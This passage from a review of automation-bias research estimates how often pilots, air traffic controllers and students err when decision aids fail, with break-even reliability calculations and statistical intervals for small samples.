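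w = ½ × [1 + (agreement − accuracy) / (1 − r)].

In an invented example, if an aid is right 60% of the time, and a student agrees with it 65% of the time and is correct 75% of the time, then the student follows 37.5% of the aid's wrong answers (w = 37.5%). The calculation would need an adjustment for unanswered pictures, which became more common after 45 minutes.

Students relied less on the aid as the two hours went on, especially when it was the less reliable one, although the researchers had expected tired students to depend on it more. On the strike task, students with the less reliable aid also became less accurate between about 45 and 105 minutes, before recovering towards the end. Learning to reject bad advice would have raised accuracy, so it cannot fully explain why reliance fell. Adding the two equations shows that when agreement and accuracy both fall, c must fall too, so students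 must have accepted fewer of the correct recommendations, unless the decline came from unanswered pictures. The researchers suggest that tired students may have treated evaluating the aid as one more task and saved effort by ignoring it.

The experiment had no unaided group, and the students knew that no real strike would follow. Military operators might decide more carefully whether to fire, or might work under rules that leave less of the decision to one person.

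*Human Perceptions of Reliability of Autonomous Drone Systems Under Dynamic Disturbances* (2026) examines how disturbances to an autonomous drone's motion affect supervisors' decisions to take over, using a test platform that combines real hardware with simulation. An overall intervention rate, like an overall acceptance rate, would not be enough to estimate error probabilities. Researchers would also need to separate the occasions when the drone could cope by itself from those when it could not.

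## How often do air traffic controllers miss conflicts when their aid fails?

Air traffic controllers look for conflicts, pairs of aircraft that will come too close unless someone intervenes. A conflict probe can predict many of them minutes in advance, but when it misses one, the controller has to find it on the radar display. In one experiment, fully qualified controllers detected only 25% of conflicts when their probe was prone to missing them. Yet an analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that they did about as well overall with that probe as without one. The 25% probably covers only the conflicts that the probe missed, which would explain how both results can be true.

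*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), the FAA analysis, describes two warning systems that US controllers used for traffic between airports. Both predict when two aircraft will be less than five nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. Conflict Alert projects each aircraft's current speed and heading two or three minutes ahead and makes the aircraft's labels flash on the radar display. Conflict Probe also uses flight plans and can predict conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, but its warnings appeared only on a second display, normally used by an assistant. A controller who overlooks a conflict that Conflict Probe missed may still get a late warning from Conflict Alert, so a risk calculation that treats every such miss as a loss of separation would be too pessimistic.

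### One missed conflict, with and without the probe

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in a simulation of free flight, a proposed system in which pilots share responsibility for deciding where to fly. In the first experiment, the conflict probe was always right, and it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. In the second, the probe failed to predict one conflict near the end of a scenario. The controllers detected the same conflict better in another session, when they worked without the probe.

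This study included a comparison that most of the experiments with professional pilots lacked, so its result is good evidence that the probe itself made misses more likely. A risk analyst also needs to know how many controllers missed the conflict in each condition, but the paper's abstract gives only the direction of the difference.

A study of this kind can also detect only a large effect. When each controller meets the conflict once with the probe and once without, only those who catch it in one condition and miss it in the other provide evidence of a difference. If there were five such controllers and all five missed it only with the probe, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time, or about 3% with six controllers.

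Controllers who missed the conflict looked at the radar display less than those who caught it. This suggests that many of them failed to look for the conflict, rather than seeing it and dismissing it because the probe gave no alert. But they may have been less careful monitors even without a probe.

### Probes that miss conflicts and probes that give false alarms

*Transitioning to Future Air Traffic Management* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2010) varied the kind of error the probe made. Twelve fully qualified controllers worked four 30-minute scenarios in which some aircraft manoeuvred freely and the controllers were responsible only for the others. The controllers detected conflicts faster and more accurately with a reliable probe than without one. They detected 25% of conflicts with a probe prone to misses and 50% with one prone to false alarms.

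The paper's abstract omits the manual detection rate and the number of conflicts behind these percentages, but the design can be partly reconstructed from figures in Rein and colleagues. They report that the miss-prone probe announced 67% of conflicts and gave no false alarms, while the false-alarm-prone probe announced every conflict and 75% of its alerts were correct. The smallest scenarios that fit these figures have three conflicts each. The miss-prone probe would announce two of the three, and the false-alarm-prone probe would announce all three and add one false alert.

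The 25% can hardly be a rate for all the conflicts, because a controller who did nothing except act on the miss-prone probe's alerts would have detected 67% of them. It is much more likely to be the rate for conflicts the probe missed. If each controller met one of these, three of the 12 detected it and nine missed it. The miss rate would then be 75%, and with so few controllers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%. (Scenarios with six conflicts, two of them unannounced, would also fit. There would then be 24 opportunities, though still only 12 controllers.)

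The 50% is harder to interpret. If the false-alarm-prone probe announced every conflict, the controllers who missed one had received a correct alert and not acted on it. That would be similar to what the busy drone pilots did when their aid gave many false alarms, and would not be an omission error. The two rates should therefore not be averaged.

The gap between 25% and 50% is also weak evidence that misses do more harm than false alarms. If the percentages are three and six of the same 12 controllers, the strongest case is that three detected the conflict only with the false-alarm-prone probe and none only with the miss-prone one. Even then, a difference that large in either direction would occur by chance one time in four. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007), an earlier conference paper that probably describes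 the same experiment, reports the difference as a marginal trend.

The conference paper also reports that controllers felt more confident about working without automation after using an imperfect probe than after using a reliable one. They had evidently noticed that the probe made mistakes, but if the reconstruction is right, they still missed most of the conflicts it did not announce. Knowing that a probe is fallible may not help much when nothing indicates which conflict it has failed to announce.

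### How overall performance can hide the misses

Rein and colleagues compared performance with and without automation using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive value means that people did better with the aid. They report practically no difference for the miss-prone probe (d = 0.07) and a significant benefit for the false-alarm-prone one (d = 0.49). The decline in performance that Rovira and Parasuraman found therefore makes more sense as a decline relative to the reliable probe than relative to manual control.

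An invented example shows how a conflict probe can leave average performance almost unchanged while controllers miss most of the conflicts it fails to announce. Suppose controllers detect 70% of conflicts without a probe. With one, they detect 95% of the conflicts it announces and 25% of those it doesn't. If the probe announces two-thirds of conflicts, controllers detect 72% overall, compared with 70% without it. But they miss 75% of the unannounced conflicts, compared with 30% without the probe.

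More generally, let r be the share of conflicts the probe announces, a the share of announced conflicts that controllers detect, u the share of unannounced ones they detect, and m the share they detect without a probe. The probe improves detection overall when

r × a + (1 − r) × u > m, or equivalently r > (m − u) / (a − u).

With the numbers above, the probe has to announce at least 64% of conflicts. Controllers may watch less carefully as a probe gets better, which would raise this threshold. If they detected only 10% of the conflicts the probe missed, the threshold would be 71%.

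Researchers have also tried to estimate such a threshold from experiments. Wickens and Dixon's 2007 review, the source of the rule that an aid should be right at least 70% of the time, scored 35 comparisons by whether the aid made a significant difference. Rein and colleagues used the size of the difference instead, in 34 comparisons from 12 studies, and fitted the line

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64.

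The line crosses zero at a reliability of 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. All nine comparisons in which people did worse with an aid came from two studies by Dixon, Wickens and their colleagues, one in the drone simulator and one with the related laboratory task. Without those two studies, the data would show no threshold. The only certified controllers in the analysis were the 12 in Rovira and Parasuraman's study, so the 65% figure comes mostly from students and pilots doing tasks other than air traffic control.

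### The FAA's conflict probe experiments

The FAA wanted a threshold because it was considering showing the probe's warnings on the main radar display. A controller working alone in heavy traffic may barely look at the second display. But controllers generally believed the probe gave too many false or unnecessary alerts, which could be distracting on the main display.

Whether the existing probe met the threshold depended on how the analysts counted reliability. FAA engineers had tested it on recorded traffic from the Washington control centre, shifting the aircraft in time to create conflicts. About 17,000 pairs of aircraft came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other. When Rein and colleagues counted the probe's silence about pairs that were not in conflict as correct responses, its reliability was above 72%, the top of their confidence interval. When they did not count these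 silences, it was below 39%, the bottom. Calling a probe "80% reliable" therefore means little unless the writer specifies which correct silences count.

The engineers also counted late alerts as misses, because the probe missed so few conflicts completely. For this probe, the failure that Metzger and Parasuraman staged was therefore rare compared with false and late alerts. Even if controllers are very likely to miss a conflict that the probe doesn't announce, the overall risk could be small.

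The FAA then tested the display with controllers. In the third study in the series, *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016), eight controllers each completed 12 sessions. The researchers varied the prediction software, the noise in the radar data and the location of the warnings. A technical problem kept some alert settings the same throughout, so controllers had an unreliable probe in more sessions than intended.

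Even so, the probe improved controllers' performance when its warnings were on the radar display, but they did not use warnings shown only on the other display. The older software gave many yellow alerts for possible near-conflicts, and controllers found these a nuisance and a distraction.

This is a good result for imperfect automation, but it doesn't contradict the high miss rates in the earlier experiments. The probe in this study was unreliable mainly because it gave too many alerts, and a controller can dismiss a false alert after looking at the two aircraft. In the earlier experiments, controllers had to notice that an alert was missing. The study's 96 sessions also came from only eight people, which limits how far its result can be generalised.

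An earlier FAA simulation with 16 certified controllers compared paper flight strips, electronic strips that indicated conflicts, and a conflict probe with a tool for trying out route changes. The tools were all working, so the simulation does not show how likely controllers are to make errors after a tool fails.

### Wrong advice on resolving a conflict

A conflict resolution aid predicts conflicts and recommends manoeuvres to resolve them. Its advice can be wrong in a way that is hard to see at first if the manoeuvre separates the two aircraft but sends one of them towards a third. The controller then has to deal with a second conflict, and its seriousness depends partly on how soon it develops.

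In *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2016) tested 24 people, half with medium traffic and half with heavy traffic. Everyone worked with a reliable aid, with no aid, and with two versions of an unreliable aid, which differed in how much time they left before a secondary conflict. Even the unreliable aid improved performance and reduced workload compared with manual control. Participants trusted the unreliable aid less but depended on it as much as before.

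The study shows little harm from the aid but gives no commission rate, because the published summary of the results does not report acceptance of wrong advice separately. Participants kept following an aid they no longer trusted, so they may have accepted some bad advice. They could also have accepted the good recommendations and corrected the bad ones in time, which would explain why their performance did not suffer.

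*Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control*, a conference paper by Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017), reports that an imperfect conflict resolution aid improved performance for both novices and professional controllers. A vertical situation display, which shows the aircraft's altitudes, also improved performance for both groups.

A later experiment suggests that an aid's first failure harms performance more than the averages imply. Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display*, found that a resolution aid improved performance by 13.7% and reduced workload by 46.4% compared with manual control. When the aid first failed, performance dropped, and the vertical display offset the drop by 30%. The wording suggests that this is a share of the loss, which would mean 70%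 of it remained even with the display.

### When a highlighting aid fails once

*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that its largest difference was in the opposite direction to the lumberjack effect. Researchers often expect this effect, in which people cope worse with a failure when the automation had been doing more of the job. The name comes from the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

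In the experiment, 192 participants did a simulated air traffic control task with one or both of two aids. A highlighting aid marked conflicts and near-misses on the map but left participants to resolve the conflicts. A more advanced aid resolved conflicts by itself. The automation failed only once for each participant. The table compares each group with the group that had only the resolving aid, and the last column assumes 48 people in each group.

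| Aids provided | What failed | Difference in miss rate | Likely difference in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | +42 percentage points | 20 more |
| Both | Both | +15 percentage points | 7 more |
| Both | Resolving only | −8 percentage points | 4 fewer |

The abstract reports differences in misses between groups but not the miss rates, though the differences set lower limits on those rates. If one group had four fewer misses than the comparison group, at least four people in the comparison group must have missed the failure. By the same reasoning, at least 24 of the 48 people with only the highlighting aid must have missed the failure, a miss rate of 50% or more.

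The 42-point difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The two smaller differences are less certain, because an exact test on these counts would give a p-value of at least 0.12 for the difference of four people and at least 0.09 for the difference of seven, whatever the comparison group's miss rate was. Participants with working highlights detected the resolving aid's failure 23.6 seconds faster, which is better evidence that the highlights help.

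Bowden and colleagues conclude that participants relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention. That makes sense, because highlights suggest that the other aircraft don't need checking. People with only the resolving aid had no highlights, so those who monitored it at all had to look at all the traffic. But the experiment had no group without automation, so the 42-point difference between the two kinds of aid doesn't show how much either one raised the miss rate above that of unaided people.

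The participants were probably students rather than controllers. The abstract does not describe them, but 192 controllers would be an unusually large sample, and the same laboratory at the University of Western Australia recruited undergraduates for a similar experiment published that year.

In that experiment, reported in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave 102 students a highlighting aid and another 102 a resolving aid. Each student worked for 90 minutes and met 30 conflicts, and the aid failed on six of them. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of these failures they caught (p = 0.14), but students with the resolving aid took 12.1 seconds longer to act.

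The contrast with the 42-point gap may come from the number of failures. When students in the experiment with repeated failures missed a conflict, an alarm sounded and the aircraft turned yellow, so they soon learned that the aid could fail and had good reason to check for other conflicts it hadn't highlighted. In Bowden and colleagues' experiment, there was no later failure where that lesson could help. The students with repeated failures had also spent an hour judging conflicts by eye beforehand, but this probably doesn't explain the contrast, because an earlier study from the laboratory without that exercise found similar accuracy with the resolving aid.

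Griffiths and colleagues also found that about 63% of the variation in whether a student caught a failure was within individuals, leaving 37% between them. By a common approximation, the 612 opportunities in each group carry about as much information as 215 independent ones (612 divided by 1 + 5 × 0.37). This estimate is rough because the percentages come from a logistic model, but it is one of the few direct measures of overdispersion in this literature.

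The variation within individuals was partly predictable from the students' ratings of their workload, fatigue and trust, which they gave every three minutes on scales from 1 to 10. When a student rated workload one point above their own average, the odds of catching the next failure fell by a factor of about 1.75. An extra point of fatigue lowered the odds by a factor of 1.40. An extra point of trust raised them by a factor of 1.36, the opposite of what one would expect if misses came mainly from too much trust. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust may reflect a better understanding of when the aid would fail. Their earlier study found that rising trust made people slower to respond, but the new one did not reproduce that, so neither result is a firm basis for predicting errors.

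*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026) describes another simulation in which air traffic automation malfunctions. Participants work for eight minutes with advanced tools, including one that slightly changes the speeds of conflicting aircraft, then eight minutes with the tools controllers have today, and finally eight minutes with advanced tools that malfunction. Traffic is heavy throughout, with up to three conflicts at once. Because the malfunctions always come last, fatigue could explain part of any decline in performance. Participants have also just worked with today's tools, which may leave them more alert than controllers whose automation fails after hours of working well.

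## How much of the error comes from having the automation?

Operators would have made some of their errors when automation fails even without it, so researchers have to subtract the error rate in an unaided control to isolate the automation's effect. The clearest comparison is in Skitka's first student experiment, where students with an aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, compared with 3% of the same events for students without one. The aid still raised students' overall scores, because it was right far more often than wrong. If all errors are equally serious, these results imply that such an aid has to be right about 80% of the time to do more good than harm.

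### Subtracting the errors people make anyway

Let q₁ be the probability that an operator errs when the automation fails, and q₀ the probability that the operator would err on the same event without automation. The automation changes the probability of error by q₁ − q₀. If q₁ is 40% and q₀ is 30%, the automation accounts for only ten of the 40 percentage points, or a quarter of the errors.

An analyst estimating the risk of a system already in service needs q₁, because every error adds to the risk, whatever its cause. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to install the automation, or how much to blame it for an accident.

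q₀ is harder to define for commission errors because, as Skitka points out, nobody can follow a wrong directive when there is no aid to give one. But people can take the same wrong action for other reasons, as some crews with paper checklists did when they shut down the wrong engine. When nothing is wrong, as with the false engine fire, a pilot who gets no alert has little reason to shut down the engine, so q₀ is probably close to zero. It can be much higher when the aid misdiagnoses a real fault.

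### One hundred events with and without an aid

Skitka's first experiment had eight trials of 8 minutes and 20 seconds each, with 100 events in total, or one every 40 seconds on average. One gauge went into the red in 56 of the events, three gauges did so at once in 22, and the aircraft passed a point on the map in the other 22.

The comparison uses the six events that the aid did not announce. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of them on average, and students without it missed 0.18. The difference is 38 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26 to 49, so the aid accounts for about 93% of the misses in the aided group. (The degrees of freedom in the report's test imply 64 people, but the other figures fit about 79, so this is probably a misprint.)

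Aviation Today, describing the 1999 journal version, also gives a miss rate of 41%, or 59% accuracy. The 65% accuracy in Skitka's report may therefore be a mistake, since 65% is also the rate at which students followed wrong directives.

Without the aid, the students missed only 3% of the unannounced events, which is surprisingly low given that they got 18% of the 88 ordinary events wrong. One reason is that any response to an unannounced event counted as noticing it, whereas an ordinary event required the correct response. The mix of events also differed. Single gauges made up a third of the unannounced events and more than half of the ordinary ones.

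A stricter scoring rule would probably reduce the difference somewhat. Suppose students without the aid also got 18% of the six events wrong, and students in both groups who responded were equally likely to press the wrong button. The error rates would then be about 50% with the aid and 18% without it, a difference of 32 points instead of 38.

Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives (65%). The unaided group's total score adds up only if everyone in it was marked correct on all six of these events. That is reasonable if the right response was to do nothing, but it means the whole 65% counts as an effect of the aid in the report's figures.

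Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. The aid announced 94% of events, but students estimated 81% on average.

In Skitka's table of correlations, students who thought the aid gave wrong directives more often made fewer omission errors (−0.35) and fewer commission errors (−0.44). The text says the opposite, that students who thought the aid was most reliable made the fewest errors, apparently because it treats a high estimate of the aid's failures as a high estimate of its reliability. The correlations do not prove that distrust prevents errors, because students gave their estimates afterwards, and those who caught more of the failures would naturally remember more of them.

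### Adding a partner, a prompt or a warning

Skitka's second experiment tested ways of reducing the errors. Everyone in it had the aid, so it adds no comparison with people working without it. The 48 pairs and 48 individuals missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of six wrong directives (54%).

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found no benefit from a partner, perhaps because the co-pilots were busy with 75 multiplication problems that stood in for navigation and radio calls. But co-pilots on real flights are often busy too.

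Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive, but it had no effect. A prompt that appears every time doesn't show which directive is wrong, so people may soon stop noticing it.

The training made a difference. Skitka told one group they could check directives, told another they must, and taught a third about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of six | Rate |
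|---|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 | 64% |
| Must check | 3.31 | 55% |
| Taught about the errors | 2.59 | 43% |

The evidence for this effect is weaker than reported. The reported test statistic (F = 12.80) does not match the means and standard deviations, which give an F of about 3.8 and a p-value of about 0.03. Skitka reports that the students taught about the errors did better than both other groups. In the same recalculation, their advantage was significant over the group told that they could check, but not over the group told that they must.

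The training helped only with commission errors. Skitka does not report how the trained students did when the aid was right. If the training also made them slower to follow correct directives, the error counts would not show that drawback.

### What the students gained from the aid

The following table shows the average number of correct responses in the first experiment.

| What the aid did | Events | With aid | Without aid | Difference |
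|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | 6.00 | −3.92 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The aid prevented about 11 errors on the ordinary events and caused about six on the others, for a net gain of five correct responses per student. This gain is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03) but less than half the gain on the 88 ordinary events alone.

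Skitka notes that the students' accuracy almost exactly matched the aid's reliability of 88%. They got about five of the 88 correctly prompted events wrong and responded correctly to 5.64 of the 12 events on which the aid failed, so they were not simply copying it. An aid that carried out its own directives would have scored 88, so having a person check it added less than one correct response in 100.

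The aid did not noticeably help with anything else. Students who had it were no better at keeping the marker on the target than students who didn't, and they rated the task as equally difficult.

### How reliable does an aid have to be?

These scores can be used to estimate a break-even reliability, at which an aid prevents as many errors as it causes. Each correct prompt raised accuracy by 12.7 percentage points (11.18/88). Each missing prompt lowered it by 37.7 points (2.26/6), and each wrong directive by 65.3 points (3.92/6). If the two kinds of failure are equally common, the average loss per failure is 51.5 points.

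Let R be the share of events on which the aid is right. The aid breaks even when

R × 12.7 = (1 − R) × 51.5,

which gives R = 51.5 / (51.5 + 12.7), or about 80%. An aid that failed only by staying silent would break even at 75%, and one that failed only by giving wrong directives would break even at 84%. Statistical uncertainty in the gain from correct prompts is enough by itself to put the 80% anywhere from about 75% to 87%. Scoring the unannounced events more strictly, as above, would lower it only to 79%.

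The calculation assumes that all errors are equally costly. Suppose instead that an error after an aid failure costs c times as much as an error on an ordinary event. The break-even reliability becomes

R = 51.5c / (51.5c + 12.7).

| Relative cost of an error after an aid failure (c) | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 97.6% |
| 100 | 99.8% |

Skitka's aid, which was 88% reliable, was worth having only if errors after its failures were less than about 1.8 times as harmful as ordinary errors. If it failed once in 10,000 events, that threshold would rise to about 2,500 times, or about 1,300 if students never caught a failure. A very reliable aid can therefore reduce total errors even if people nearly always follow it when it is wrong, as long as it prevents enough ordinary errors. It is worth having if its failures also do not lead to disproportionately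 bad outcomes.

The two kinds of failure can also differ in how much harm they do. If following a wrong directive is ten times as harmful as any other error, perhaps because the directive is to shut down an engine, the break-even reliability rises to 96%.

The 80% break-even reliability is higher than the estimates from pooled studies. Wickens and Dixon's review put it at 70%, with a confidence interval from 63% to 77%, and Rein and colleagues put it at 65%, or 62% without the two most extreme comparisons. One likely reason is that the calculation assumes students behave the same way however reliable the aid is, whereas people who use a poor aid learn to check it. In Dixon and colleagues' laboratory task, students accepted only 35% of false alarms and missed about as many unannounced failures as unaided students would have. If Skitka's students had adapted to a poor aid in the same way and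 still benefited as much from correct prompts, the break-even reliability would have been about 58%. In practice they might have lost some of that benefit, because checking takes time.

Skitka's experiment also looks less favourable to automation in the pooled analysis than in her own NASA report. Rein and colleagues estimated its effect from incomplete data and entered it as zero (d = 0.00), but the overall scores in the NASA report give a d of about 0.50. The zero may be for a different measure, such as tracking, where the difference was not significant. Rein and colleagues found that adjusting or removing their estimated values made no meaningful difference to their results.

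### Comparisons outside Skitka's experiment

Several of the studies of pilots and one of the laboratory studies also allow a comparison of failed automation with some form of manual control. The differences below are in percentage points.

| Study and error | When automation failed | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic checklist: shut down the wrong engine | 75% | 25% | +50 |
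| Flight planning: chose the poor route | 40% | 10% | +30 |
| Icing aid: stalled | 89% | 30% or 37.5% | +59 or +51 |
| Autopilot hiding ice: noticed too late | 40% | 0% | +40 |
| Dixon's laboratory task: missed an unannounced failure | 5% | about 6% | about −1 |

The checklist comparison is between two aids, because a paper checklist is also an aid. Mosier, Palmer and Degani also compared crews who worked from memory with crews who worked from a checklist. They concluded that working from memory and using a checklist that displays the state of the aircraft's systems both discourage crews from gathering information. Crews with no checklist might therefore have done worse than those with a paper one, so the 50-point difference does not show how much harm comes from having a checklist at all.

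The laboratory task is the exception in the table, probably because the students knew their aid would miss failures. In the other studies, people had more reason to trust the automation or had not been warned about the particular failure.

The break-even calculation can also be done for stalls in Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment. Accurate information reduced the stall rate from 30% to 18%, or by 12 points, and inaccurate information raised it by 59 points. The break-even reliability is therefore 59 / (59 + 12), or 83%. With the alternative baseline of 37.5%, it falls to 73%. The aid was probably right on 75% of approaches with ice, which is between the two thresholds.

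The table includes no air traffic control studies. Metzger and Parasuraman compared conflict probes with manual control, as did Rovira and Parasuraman, but their abstracts do not give the manual miss rate for the conflicts that the probes failed to announce. Without that rate, we can't calculate how much of the 75% that controllers probably missed with the miss-prone probe was due to having the probe.

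### Studies with no unaided control

Many of the best-known error rates can't show how much of the error comes from automation, because the experiments had no group that faced the same events without it. This is true of Mosier's 1998 simulation with single pilots, the 2001 simulation with professional crews, Pritchett's helicopter experiment, McGuirl and Sarter's test of confidence displays, Bowden's experiment with highlighting and resolving aids, and the University of Central Florida study of drone supervisors. Rein and colleagues dropped four studies from Wickens and Dixon's review because their baselines were not comparable enough. One was a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh that researchers often cite as evidence of complacency.

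A missing baseline matters less for some of these results than for others. Pilots would probably not have shut down a healthy engine without the false fire message, so almost all of that error rate reflects the message. In Pritchett's experiment, all 12 pilots had earlier handled a similar engine failure correctly, which suggests that few would have shut down the good engine unprompted, although they had the screen's help that time too.

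The baseline matters more for the 55% of unannounced events that Mosier's pilots missed. The automation added 52 percentage points if pilots without it would have missed 3%, the rate among Skitka's students, but only 23 if they would have missed 32%, the pooled rate for unexpected events in the NASA analysis. A busy pilot tuning a radio by hand can also enter the wrong frequency without noticing, and the 1998 simulation did not measure how often that happens.

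## What error probabilities do the results support, and how well do the studies agree?

In most of these experiments, operators erred 30% to 75% of the times the automation failed. Few of the rates are precise, because many come from 20 people or fewer. The rates for a given kind of error also differ between studies, so an average is a poor predictor of the rate for an untested system. For unannounced events, the average miss rate across four experiments is 32%, but the rate in another experiment could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 80%.

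The table lists the rates that estimate the probability of an error after the automation has failed.

| Study and operators | Automation failure | What counted as an error | Errors / opportunities | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosier and colleagues (1998), airline pilots | False warning: engine fire | Shutting down the engine | All or nearly all; number not given | About 100% | Unknown |
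| Skitka, first experiment, 39 students | False warning: wrong directive | Response that matched the directive | 153/234 | 65% | 56–75% |
| Skitka, second experiment, 96 student crews | False warning: wrong directive | Response that matched the directive | 312/576 | 54% | 48–60% |
| Dixon and colleagues, 8 students | False warning: gauge failure | Accepting the alarm | About 90/256 | 35% | About 19–55% |
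| Mosier, Palmer and Degani, airline crews | Wrong advice: checklist | Shutting down the better engine | Probably 3/4 | 75% | 19–99% |
| Layton and colleagues, 10 airline pilots | Wrong advice: route | Choosing the poor route | 4/10 | 40% | 12–74% |
| Pritchett, 12 Army pilots | Wrong advice: diagnosis | Shutting down the good engine | 4/12 | 33% | 10–65% |
| Pritchett, same pilots | Wrong advice: diagnosis | Starting to follow the advice | Up to 7/12 | 58% | 28–85% |
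| Mosier and colleagues (1998), airline pilots | Unannounced event: three kinds | Missing the event | Not given | About 55% | Unknown |
| Skitka, first experiment, 39 students | Unannounced event: gauge or map | No response | 95/234 | 41% | 29–52% |
| Skitka, second experiment, 96 student crews | Unannounced event: gauge or map | No response | 178/576 | 31% | 25–37% |
| Van den Eijkel, 20 pilots | Unannounced event: ice hidden by autopilot | Noticing only after the nose began to rise | 8/20 | 40% | 19–64% |
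| Dixon and colleagues, 7 students | Unannounced event: gauge failure | Missing the failure | About 11/224 | 5% | About 0–21% |
| Rovira and Parasuraman, 12 controllers | Missed conflict | Failing to detect the conflict | Probably 9/12 | 75% | 43–95% |
| Metzger and Parasuraman, controllers | Missed conflict | Failing to detect the conflict | Not given | Not given | Unknown |

The estimates here exclude some well-known percentages because they measure something else. The 89% stall rate in icing approaches depends on how pilots flew the recovery as well as on whether they accepted the advice. Busy drone pilots missed 58% of equipment failures, but the aid had announced most of the ones they missed. The 32% miss rate in NASA's analysis of off-nominal events comes mainly from events in which no automation failed.

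### Exact intervals for small counts

Where each person or crew encountered one event, the table gives exact binomial intervals. If the true error probability were at the lower limit, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many errors as were observed. If it were at the upper limit, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or fewer.

Nine of the 12 controllers probably missed the conflict. The chance of nine or more misses would be 2.5% if the true miss probability were 43%, and the chance of nine or fewer would be 2.5% if it were 94.5%. The interval therefore runs from 43% to about 95%.

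The calculation is simpler when everyone errs. The upper limit is then 100%. The lower limit is the value of p at which all n people would err with a probability of 2.5%:

pⁿ = 0.025, or equivalently p = 0.025^(1/n).

When everyone in a study errs, the lower 95% confidence limit on the true error rate is 86% for 25 people, 83% for 20 and 69% for ten. Some analysts prefer to put the whole 5% into the lower tail because the rate cannot be above 100%, which raises the limit for 20 people to 86%. The same formula gives an upper limit when nobody errs. None of van den Eijkel's 20 pilots noticed the ice too late when flying by hand, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%.

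These intervals are wide because a yes-or-no result from one person carries little information. If five out of ten pilots err, the interval runs from 19% to 81%. Narrowing it to 10 percentage points either side of 50% takes about 100 pilots. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues write in *Predicting Pilot Error in NextGen* that a sample of eight to ten pilots is often large enough to evaluate routine performance but lacks the statistical power to show how pilots respond to off-nominal events.

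An exact interval accounts only for chance variation in who took part and how they responded. The counts for the checklist crews and the controllers are reconstructions, so they may also contain errors that the interval does not cover.

### Why repeated events from one person count for less

Skitka's experiments include hundreds of opportunities for error, but each student or crew supplied six for each kind of error. Applying the binomial formula to the pooled opportunities is correct only if everyone has the same error probability and each response is independent of the others. The next table compares the number of wrong directives that students in the first experiment followed with the number expected under those assumptions.

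| Wrong directives followed | Students observed | Students expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 7 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 9 | 9.7 |
| 6 | 9 | 3.0 |

If errors were independent and all had a probability of 65.4%, more students would fall in the middle and fewer near the ends. The mean is 3.92 errors and the variance is 2.97, whereas independent errors would have a variance of 6 × 0.654 × 0.346 = 1.36. The observed variance is about 2.2 times that, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments.

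Dividing 234 by 2.2 gives the effective sample size, about 107 independent opportunities. The interval widens accordingly, from 59–71% to 56–75%. (The table of rates uses the second interval, which comes from the variation between students' totals.)

The other results from Skitka's report show similar overdispersion. In the second experiment, the variance was about 2.4 times the binomial value for wrong directives and 2.6 times for unannounced events. The training accounts for little of the excess, because the ratio for wrong directives is still 2.3 within the training groups. Overdispersion also explains why only 51% of crews missed at least one of the six unannounced events. If every crew had missed each event with a probability of 31%, 89% would have missed at least one.

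The totals may be spread out because some students trust automation more than others. They would also spread out if all students started with the same error probability but learned different lessons along the way. A student who catches one wrong directive has a reason to check the next, but a student who follows it without noticing does not. The totals alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

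For a risk calculation with a single failure and an operator chosen at random, 65% is still the right average. With repeated failures, the same operator is more likely to err every time than this average suggests, because errors cluster in the same people. If errors were independent, an operator would have a 43% chance of following two wrong directives and an 8% chance of following six. In the student data, the figure for two was 48%, and 23% of the students followed all six.

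The size of the correction depends on the number of events per person. If m is that number and ρ is the correlation between two responses from the same person, the variance is inflated by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With six events and an inflation of 2.2, ρ is about 0.24. Dixon and colleagues did not report how much their students differed, so the intervals for their experiment use this value. Each student had 32 false alarms, which makes the inflation about 8.3 and reduces the 256 opportunities to the equivalent of 31 independent ones. The correlation of 0.37 that Griffiths and colleagues found in their conflict-detection task would reduce them to about 20.

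Giving each person more events soon adds little information about the average error rate. However many events one person meets, their responses provide no more information about that average than 1/ρ independent responses, which is about four if ρ is 0.24. Eight students could therefore provide no more information than about 34 independent responses. To estimate an average error rate more precisely, researchers should recruit more people and accept fewer events from each.

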